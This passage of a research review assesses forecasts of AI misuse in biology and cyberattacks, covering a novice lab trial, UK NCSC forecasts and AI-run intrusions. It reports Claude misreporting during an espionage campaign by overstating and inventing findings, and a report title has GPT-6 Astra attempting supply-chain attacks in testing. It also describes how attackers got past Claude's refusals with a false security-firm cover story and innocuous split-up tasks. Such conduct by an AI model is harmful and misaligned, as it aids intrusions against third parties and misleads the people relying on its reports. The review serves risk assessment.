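Virologists made the worst predictions of success rates. Their median forecast was 30 per cent for the internet group and 40 per cent for the AI group, while the superforecasters said 8 and 16. Perhaps people who do these procedures every week forget how hard they once were. But the virologists were closest on the relative effect. Their forecasts implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.33, near the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Parry and colleagues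 warn that the differences between groups are noisy because there were only 17 virologists.

The panel had also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least a trillion dollars in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

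This revision is small for such a large surprise, but it is reasonable. The definition covers laboratory accidents, state programmes and attacks by trained scientists, and a trial of undergraduates provides little evidence about any of those. The revision is also small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold gap. Their answers were closer together in the second survey, partly because they had seen one another's forecasts by then and imitated them.

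These results fit badly with the institute's earlier study, in which the median expert said the risk would be 1.5 per cent once AI matched the best virologists. AI had done so by the time of the second survey, yet a mostly different kind of panel put the risk of a slightly broader event at 0.3 per cent. Safeguards and the change of panel might each explain part of the drop, but the simplest reading is that people found the test score more frightening when it was hypothetical than after AI had reached it and the world looked much the same.

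### The same models on a computer

In February 2026, the same month as the trial's results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. The study gave 57 novices sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without AI. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and typically did one long task each, either with AI or without it. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for laboratory work has a range that ends at 2.62, so the two ranges don't quite overlap.

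AI progress between the two studies can't explain the gap, because both used largely the same models. Participants in both had access to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and, for at least part of the time, Claude Opus 4.

Novices with AI were "four times as accurate", but that doesn't show they were competent. Absolute scores on the computer tasks were still low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical reading of the paper, puts them at about 5 per cent correct without AI and 17 per cent with it. It also points out that the only task that really tested dangerous abilities gave the noisiest results.

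Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had the internet but no AI, and they had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study generally aimed to give novices ample time. The difference in time may explain some of the novices' lead.

More surprisingly, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. A novice could have done well by copying out the model's answer, but many evidently ignored good advice or asked poor questions. Uplift on a computer task therefore largely measures how much of the model's own ability a person manages to use. In a laboratory, the model can't do the task itself, so a beginner has to draw out what it knows by asking questions and then do the work by hand.

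Planning falls somewhere between the two. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds (range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 10 in 100 people succeed with only the internet, multiplying the odds by 4.7 gives about 34 in 100, a little over three times as many. If 40 succeed, it gives about 76, less than twice as many. The institute doesn't state the underlying rates alongside the odds, so either could be true.

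Transformer also quotes the institute's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, but the quote leaves out how novices do without one. Without any AI, more than half of Active Site's internet group grew human cells, a task many specialists had thought depended on personal instruction.

### Why the help didn't reach the bench

In *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia author compares the two February papers and considers them the most rigorous attempts so far to study the question empirically. The two papers don't explain why a model that beats virologists on a test gave so little help to a beginner with eight weeks and a full laboratory.

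Experts write the test questions, using the right vocabulary and including the relevant details. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice doesn't know which details matter, can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and doesn't know what to ask next. Their participants' opinions fit this explanation. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it was helping, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense if much of the work is easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

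Righetti thinks the trial may understate what people could achieve outside it, because many participants were slow to learn how to use the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at growing cells. This doesn't refute Righetti, because heavy users weren't necessarily skilled users, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

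The newest work suggests a simpler cause, that the models often gave wrong advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at a step in the DNA task that people do entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces from a set. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group who requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, so poor lab technique had seemed to be the main obstacle.

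The notebooks showed that many of the 56 people had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, only 29 used both the right pieces and a method that could work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of all 56, so the practical part of the task was perhaps half as hard as it had looked.

The 41 per cent is probably on the high side, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. But if it held for all 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, about 25 of the group's 77 members would have finished the DNA task. That would be 32 per cent, a real uplift over the internet group's 18 per cent. It still wouldn't have changed the main result much by itself, because only 18 per cent of the AI group succeeded at producing the virus, and finishing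 all three core tasks requires that one.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, and they are probably right about the direction. But they showed better advice on only one step, and a trial would have to show that novices can use it.

In other recent tests, the remaining difficulty was judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. Unlike a novice working alone, a professional can supply such a hint without noticing.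 The scoring depends on what each laboratory decided, which may not always have been the only good choice.

OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in November 2026 in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test based on raw data from routine experiments. The company reasoned that earlier tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Professionals seem to face the same limit. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

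### What the forecasters expect now

After seeing the trial's result, Parry and colleagues' panel predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated it with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group was 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

These forecasters seem to have recently learned not to expect much. The same institute's earlier respondents expected slow progress on the virology test and were wrong within months. An ability that needs several things to go right can stay near zero for years, then climb quickly once models stop making one or two common mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues have found that models have already stopped making some mistakes. But the panel was too optimistic about novices last time, and none of the newer evidence shows beginners finishing the hard tasks.

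Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial, and a repeat could easily detect a dramatic change. The panel said that if 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the internet group finished, its median estimate of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. By a standard calculation, fewer than 50 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that wide. Detecting a rise from 6.6 to 11 per cent would take about 650 people in each group. So if the forecasters are right about 2030, another trial of 153 people would most likely find nothing significant, and commentators would again report that AI doesn't help.

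### Which capability the warnings meant

AI test scores reached the level the experts considered dangerous years earlier than they expected, but AI gave novices much less practical help than the later panel predicted. Someone who says in 2026 that "the capability has arrived" could be right about test scores and wrong about practical help, so whether a warning was right depends on which ability it described.

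Amodei's written testimony was about hard-to-find knowledge. Test scores and planning exercises bear directly on that claim, and by mid-2025 the results had moved a long way towards it. Even so, a model that repeatedly recommends the wrong materials hasn't filled in all the missing pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues' finding is evidence against the forecast for the models of summer 2025, at the start of Amodei's window, though their comparison with 2026 models somewhat supports it by the window's end.

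Soice and colleagues had made a stronger claim, that chatbots would put known pandemic viruses within reach of almost anyone. Active Site's trial is the closest thing to a test of that claim. Novices had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory, models without their usual filters and an easier virus than influenza. Nineteen in twenty didn't finish, even though the researchers had spared them the work of obtaining supplies, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project.

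Amodei's spoken version, in which AI enables "many more actors" to carry out large attacks, also depends on people's hands-on skills. One can fairly say that the models of mid-2025 did not yet enable this. Judging the models of late 2026 would require a new trial, because Hong and colleagues' participants never used them.

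## The UK cyber agency's forecasts of January 2024 and May 2025

Few early warnings about AI misuse came with a probability, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gave one for most of its forecasts about AI and hacking. It published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the next two years, on 24 January 2024, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025.

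Outsiders can check only some of these forecasts, although their dates and graded probabilities should make them among the easiest warnings of the period to check. Most of the judgements the agency was surest of are ones that nobody could have found false.

### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts express probability in seven set phrases, called the probability yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the approximate range for each phrase.

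| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express probabilities in words because most of their judgements don't rest on numerical data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look more exact than it is. The government also tells them to avoid sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a probability without stating one. Harris's statement about AI-formulated bioweapons would break that rule.

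An event described as "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten. "Realistic possibility" means nearly even odds, though it sounds like a small chance worth bearing in mind. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes a public quiz in which people's estimates varied more for that phrase than for any other.

Analysts can also rate their confidence in a probability estimate as high, moderate or low, depending on how solid the grounds for it are. The NCSC printed the probability yardstick in both assessments but gave no confidence ratings, so readers can't tell which uses of "almost certainly" have the best evidence behind them.

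The UK government had used the same yardstick in *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* in October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international AI safety summit. It expected AI to amplify existing risks more than create new ones, and thought AI was "unlikely" to fully automate hacking by 2025. On weapons, it judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks. Kaelber and Panjabi made much the same point about viruses in 2026.

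### The January 2024 forecast

The NCSC's main judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It expected much of the gain to come early in an attack, during reconnaissance and social engineering. In reconnaissance, attackers research a target and look for a way in. In social engineering, they trick people into giving up passwords or access, often with fraudulent "phishing" emails. A chatbot can write a convincing email without the spelling and translation mistakes that used to give such messages away. The agency also expected AI to help attackers find the valuable parts of stolen data.

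Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment. Criminals often get in through phishing, so better phishing should give them more victims, and the agency judged that this would "likely" (a probability of 55 to 75 per cent) add to the global ransomware threat. But the NCSC's press release the same day put ransomware in the headline and included it among the attacks that AI would "almost certainly" (at least 95 per cent) increase. Amodei also made his forecast to the Senate stronger when he repeated it aloud.

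The agency was more doubtful that AI would help with the harder parts of hacking, and thought that writing malware and finding new flaws would still depend on human experts in the near term. An AI system would need training on a large stock of good examples to produce malware that evades security filters, and the agency saw a "realistic possibility" that some states had such a stock. It therefore judged more advanced uses "unlikely to be realised before 2025". Lindy Cameron, then the agency's chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary".

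The agency also estimated how much each type of attacker would gain over the two years.

| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, commercial hacking firms, organised criminals | Less-skilled criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
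| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Getting data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The scale runs from minimal to moderate to plain "uplift" to significant, so "moderate uplift" is, confusingly, less than "uplift". The agency gave no units and described no trial behind its ratings, so nobody can compare them directly with the results of the biology trials. Still, the forecast for beginners is similar to what Hong and colleagues later found in the laboratory. The agency expected AI to help novice hackers start an attack, but not to help them with the work inside the network.

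The table's entries for malware conflict with the text. The agency judged it "highly likely" that any limited gain would go only to attackers who were already capable, but the table shows beginners gaining more than organised criminals. The agency could therefore have cited part of its forecast as correct whether or not beginners started producing effective malware in 2025.

The agency also assumed in its forecast that there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years. Its example of transformative AI was a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, and it warned that a breakthrough could have serious consequences for malware and for attacks on unknown flaws. The agency was right to state the assumption openly, because PHIA, the office that sets standards for British intelligence analysts, tells them to understand how a wrong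 assumption would affect a judgement.

But the agency didn't explain how anyone would recognise a significant breakthrough. If criminals had been running fully automated attacks by mid-2025, it could have replied that there must have been a breakthrough, with the attacks as the only proof. The assumption that there would be none would therefore excuse the NCSC if more happened than it forecast, whereas Amodei's condition about guardrails would excuse him if nothing happened. On a strict reading of the agency's own example, though, the assumption held to the end of 2025, so it is fair to judge the forecast as written.

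### The May 2025 update

The May 2025 forecast moved the emphasis from phishing to software flaws. The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find and exploit these flaws.

Releasing a security fix also shows attackers that a flaw exists, and they race to exploit the flaw in systems that haven't installed the fix. The agency wrote that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would "almost certainly" shrink it further. By 2027 this would mean more attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The agency also thought it "highly likely" that AI would help skilled attackers with zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet.

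The agency expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attackers and a large proportion that don't. It gave only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, and said the divide would "almost certainly" exist. These are the same judgement if only universal access could prevent a divide, because a probability of at most 5 per cent for universal access then means a probability of at least 95 per cent for a divide.

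The agency judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", which on the yardstick means a 25 to 35 per cent chance that somebody develops them. The next sentence, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop", gives no probability. A security manager who remembered only that sentence would plan as if fully automated attacks had been ruled out.

In May 2025 the agency dropped the assumption about breakthroughs and wrote instead that "Technical surprise is likely", which means a 55 to 75 per cent chance on the yardstick. This was honest about a fast-moving field, but it also lets the agency explain almost any wrong forecast as a surprise it had expected.

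### Scores at the end of 2025

The deadline "to 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year. In October 2023 the government used the phrase interchangeably with "over the next 18 months", which points to April 2025. The ambiguity doesn't change any score below, but it will matter for "to 2027", which could mean the end of 2026 or the end of 2027.

| Made in | Judgement | Stated probability | Position at the end of 2025 |
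|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI will fully automate hacking by 2025 | Unlikely | Had not happened |
| October 2023 | Open-source models will overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 | Highly unlikely | Had not happened |
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | No way to score AI's part; volume mixed, impact apparently up |
| January 2024 | AI will make reconnaissance and social engineering more effective and harder to detect | Almost certain | Probably right, but on testimony and not measurement |
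| January 2024 | AI-assisted access will add to the ransomware threat | Likely | No way to score |
| January 2024 | More advanced uses will arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | No clear public case by then |
| May 2025 | AI will speed up the exploitation of known flaws by 2027 | Almost certain | Still open |
| May 2025 | There will be a digital divide | Almost certain | Arguably true before the forecast |
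| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks will arrive by 2027 | Unlikely | Had not happened; still open |

The volume of attacks is the most important of these. The NCSC helped with 371 incidents in the year to August 2023 and 430 in the next, according to its *Annual Review 2024* (2024). In the year to August 2025 it handled 429, while the reports it received fell from 1,957 to 1,727, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). By these counts, volume rose in the year to August 2024 but not in the year after.

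"Nationally significant" incidents rose from 89 to 204 between the last two of those years, from about a fifth of the caseload to nearly half. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* (2025) adds that 18 were "highly significant", up almost 50 per cent. Attacks may well have become more damaging, but the total hardly changed, so part of the increase could reflect which cases reached the agency or how its staff classified them.

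In the government's annual survey, by contrast, the share of businesses reporting a breach or attack in the previous 12 months fell from 50 per cent in 2023/24 to 43 per cent in each of the next two years (Reuters, 2026). If AI was increasing the number of attacks on ordinary firms, the survey didn't show it.

However, a survey can count only the attacks that people notice. According to the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), the fall came mainly from small firms identifying less phishing. The NCSC had forecast that AI would make phishing harder to identify, so the fall could mean either that criminals sent fewer fraudulent emails or that they sent more convincing ones. The second explanation would be consistent with the forecast.

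Ransomware figures depend on the definition. The NCSC received 317 ransomware reports in the year to August 2024, up from 297 the year before. The government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) shows that ransomware attacks affected 3 per cent of businesses in each of the two previous years, and then 1 per cent. But LevelBlue (2025), a security company, reports from the 2025 survey that ransomware crime, apparently a narrower category, rose from under 0.5 per cent of businesses to 1 per cent, or about 19,000 firms, in the same year that the broader measure stayed at 3 per cent.

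### AI's part in the attacks

None of these figures counts AI-assisted attacks separately. In December 2024 the NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated"* (2024) said that criminals used AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but did not estimate by how much. In October 2025 the agency reported, as quoted in The Independent, that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using large language models to evade detection. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2025) summarises a similar finding by the EU's cyber agency, which reviewed 4,875 incidents and described attackers using AI to improve phishing and automate social engineering.

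All this is good evidence that attackers use AI, and it fits the forecast that they would use it to enhance existing methods. Computer Weekly's *China responsible for rising cyber attacks, says NCSC* reported the agency's view in October 2025 that hostile states had not yet used AI for novel attacks. But the evidence doesn't show whether attackers gain from using AI, because there is no control group of criminals working without it.

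Other causes could explain a rise. The NCSC blamed conflicts, including Russia's war in Ukraine, for a volatile threat in 2024. The year to August 2025 was the third in a row in which highly significant incidents increased, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks increase over 50% in past year, UK security agency says* (2025), so the trend started before the agency's forecast. Law enforcement also worked against a rise. In 2024 the National Crime Agency and its foreign partners took control of the infrastructure of LockBit, then the leading ransomware group.

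The evidence on phishing is a little more direct. Among businesses that had suffered any breach or attack, the share that had suffered only phishing rose from 45 to 51 per cent between the last two surveys. Since 43 per cent of businesses reported a breach or attack in both surveys, phishing-only firms rose from about 19 to 22 per cent of all businesses, while firms hit by anything else fell from about 24 to 21 per cent. People the government interviewed thought phishing had become easier for attackers. Respondents to the 2025 survey were especially worried about AI-powered impersonation, according to Slaughter and May's *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2025). All of this fits what the NCSC expected, but impressions of how criminals work are weak evidence, and by then the people interviewed had probably heard many warnings about AI.

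The agency's judgement about advanced uses held up well, though secret uses by states could have escaped notice. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an AI agent did most of the work, but people still made key decisions, and the campaign came after the forecast period had ended. The agency's reasoning was less accurate than its conclusion. It thought attackers would need their own high-quality training data to automate much of their work, but Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by late 2026 they were relying on ready-made hacking software and cheap open models.

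The forecast of a digital divide is hard to score for a different reason. Some organisations have always been slower than others to fix their systems, and in 2024, before the forecast, 28 per cent of the UK public sector's IT already consisted of "risky legacy" systems, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. Testing the forecast would require measuring whether AI widened the gap, and the agency named no measure. HSToday reports that three known flaws lay behind 29 of the incidents the NCSC handled in 2025, but this does not show whether AI helped anyone exploit them.

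### Could "will increase the volume" have been false?

The forecast that AI would "increase the volume" of attacks could mean that the total number would rise, or that AI would cause more attacks than there would otherwise have been. The wording fits the second meaning better. By the business survey, the total did not rise, so the forecast was wrong in the first sense. That result can't refute the second, because the total can fall for other reasons while AI is still adding to it.

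Under that second meaning, the forecast was also nearly certain to be true on the day the agency published it. The agency had already judged that every type of attacker was using AI. Unless the tools were useless, at least one attack would succeed that would otherwise have failed, and one extra attack is an increase, so the agency risked little by saying "almost certainly". A forecast that AI would play a part in a tenth of successful break-ins by January 2026 would have been far more informative, even at 60 per cent probability.

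The NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had managed to harness AI. This reasoning is circular, because the agency predicts that AI will cause a rise and then treats a rise as evidence that attackers are using AI successfully. Under this rule, extra attacks caused by a war would confirm the forecast. The agency didn't add that an absence of growth would indicate that attackers had not managed to harness AI.

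A fall in attacks wouldn't have counted against the forecast either. The agency wrote in January 2024 that AI would also help defenders and so offset some of the threat, and in December 2024 it expected AI to help defenders more than attackers. Both claims are reasonable, but together with the forecast of more attacks they cover almost every outcome. The agency draws on classified intelligence and may know much more than it publishes about which attacks involved AI, so it may be able to score its own forecast even though the public can't.

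The same problem affects many of the firmest judgements. Five of the six key judgements of May 2025 contain the words "almost certainly". One of these five is that insufficient security will give attackers more opportunity, which is close to true by definition. In October 2023 the government judged that threats nobody had anticipated would "almost certainly" emerge. A new threat would confirm that judgement, but the lack of one would not refute it, because one could still emerge later.

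The judgements about what probably would not happen are easier to test, because a single clear case would count against them. Even so, they give limited information about how good the forecaster is. The deadlines have passed for two "unlikely" events, full automation of hacking by 2025 and more advanced uses before 2025. If the events were independent and each had a 30 per cent chance, the chance that neither would happen was about 50 per cent (0.7 × 0.7). If each had a 5 per cent chance, it was about 90 per cent. The actual outcome, that neither happened, is less than twice as likely under the second assumption as under the first, so it can't show whether "unlikely" was accurate or overstated the risk. The two events are also related, which makes the evidence weaker still.

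Some of the agency's newer judgements are easier to check. In 2026 it thought it "highly likely" that by 2028 people would use AI tools to exploit known weaknesses in ageing technology across critical infrastructure, according to The Record. That is a lower probability than "almost certainly", but the agency specified the kind of weakness and target, so investigators could confirm the forecast if they found such attacks. The "marked rise" that the NCSC reported in November 2026 also concerned AI-assisted attacks, and victims in several sectors identified the hacking software involved. If the agency counts those attacks directly, it doesn't have to infer AI's role from the total number of attacks.

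## AI-run intrusions and the cyber thresholds of 2025 and 2026

The NCSC could say little about how many attacks involved AI because nobody was counting them separately. From late 2025, companies and government agencies began describing specific attacks in which AI carried out much of the operation. Anthropic reported the first large one in November 2025, six months after the NCSC had judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027".

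### The campaign against thirty organisations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. Over ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts it identified, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

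The hackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside their own software, which divided an attack into small technical jobs and passed them to separate copies of the model. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defences. Once a person had entered a target, the copies of Claude surveyed its systems, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The copies also kept records so that another operator could take over.

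Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People picked the targets and decided when to move from surveying a system to breaking in, when to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours on a victim's database and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

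People did only about 3 to 5 per cent of the work in those examples, measured by time, which is less than Anthropic's overall estimate. But in that time they made every decision about whom to attack and what to steal, so the percentages understate how much the campaign depended on them. If the operators had stopped answering, the attack would have stalled at the next approval.

Claude also made mistakes that the operators had to catch. It often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign was therefore compatible with the NCSC's May 2025 judgement that skilled people would stay involved.

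### What security researchers doubted

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. This is a fair complaint. Security companies usually publish technical traces of an attack, such as network addresses, so that other organisations can check whether the same hackers have targeted them. Anthropic published none and named no victims. It had shared information privately, but everyone else had to take its word for the link to China, the number of break-ins and the 80 to 90 per cent figure.

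That last figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic derived it from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. But measured by volume, ordinary scanning software would do nearly all the work in any attack, because it sends thousands of requests for each command a person types. Claude's contribution was new because it read the results and chose the next step. Anthropic had better evidence for this: much more data went into the model than came out as text, which suggests that Claude was analysing stolen files and not just answering an operator's questions.

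Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, asked why Claude would do what attackers wanted when it so often refuses or misleads other users. Anthropic's account answers most of his question. The hackers got past the refusals by using their cover story and splitting up the work. Claude did mislead them too, which may be one reason most of the 30 targets apparently escaped.

The British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the attackers had not invented anything new. Anthropic agrees that they relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, but argues that Claude let them run those tools against many targets at once, at a speed no human team could match. The size of that uplift is unknown because nobody knows how the same operators would have done without Claude. If they could have attacked only six organisations by hand and got into two, getting into five out of 30 would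 be a lower success rate but two and a half times as many victims. If they would have got into five anyway, Claude only saved them labour.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells Claude to defenders and recommended AI for defence in the same publication. But in 2026 Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike described Chinese groups using AI agents in a similar way. Their reports make Anthropic's 2025 account easier to believe, although they can't confirm its numbers.

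### Finding software flaws by machine

Attackers often get into systems through software flaws, and by 2025 AI could find flaws that people had missed. In August 2025 Google announced the first 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's security researchers. The agent found and reproduced each flaw on its own, and a person checked it before Google reported it to the software's maintainers. A month earlier Google had announced that Big Sleep had found a flaw, previously known only to attackers, in SQLite, a very widely used database program. Google believed it had acted in time to stop them from using it.

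The US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge the same August. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted the flaws in real open-source programs, which made the results easy to score. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. Those 18 are probably better evidence of practical ability, because a planted flaw may be easier to spot than one that experienced programmers have overlooked for years.

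The number of flaws found grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious ones, including some in major operating systems, according to New Zealand's NCSC in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. The surge had come by November. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month, according to the British agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

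More fixes help anyone who installs them promptly, but each one also starts the race with attackers that the NCSC described in May 2025.

### OpenAI's forecast about its own models

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating attacks from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. On 18 November 2025, five days after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, OpenAI released a programming model that it placed below this threshold. But it wrote in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It had written almost the same about biology in February, five months before it began treating ChatGPT agent as High in that field.

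OpenAI had studied past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat it without being caught. It used one set of tests for each skill. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much better than GPT-5, released in August, on the second set, which involved attacking small simulated networks. GPT-5 had failed all four scenarios for which OpenAI published both models' scores, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed them all. Of four newer scenarios, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed two, got through one because of a mistake in the set-up, and failed the hardest.

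An outside testing company, Irregular, saw no such progress. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of its 17 medium challenges and none of its 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. Irregular didn't have time to experiment much with the feature that lets the newer model keep working through very long tasks, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, Irregular's results alone would have given little reason in November to expect a High model soon.

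OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published 79 days later on 5 February, announced the first model that the company was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI chose this classification as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold, much as Anthropic had activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three sets of tests, which OpenAI had said beforehand was necessary but not sufficient for High.

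The last step to the threshold was small on at least one of the tests. GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model, had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI measures this with a test in which models try to break into web applications with known kinds of flaw. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex 90 per cent. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. The two models did equally well on competition-style hacking puzzles. OpenAI also weighed results from its simulated networks and other evidence, so its decision didn't depend on those three attempts, but there seems to have been no dramatic change between the two releases.

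The November forecast holds up on all three readings. On the loosest, it came true in eleven weeks, though only by OpenAI's own tests. In April 2026, about five months after the forecast, the thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview found and its working exploits made it hard to deny that some model had met the second half of OpenAI's definition. The first half requires a model to defeat a reasonably hardened network, and the public evidence for that dates from 1 December 2026, just over a year after the forecast. The forecast's "near future" is vague, but a year is about as long as most readers would allow.

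To reach Critical, OpenAI's top cyber level, a model must be able to do one of two things without human intervention. It must either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. While preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the model reaching this level. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that when the model came out, OpenAI classed it as the company's first to reach Critical.

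| Date | Model | OpenAI's classification in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High, but expects models to cross it soon |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High because it could not rule it out |
| 2026, before release | GPT-6 Astra | Could not rule out Critical |
| 2026, at release | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |
| 17 November 2026 | Both GPT-6.2 models | Critical |

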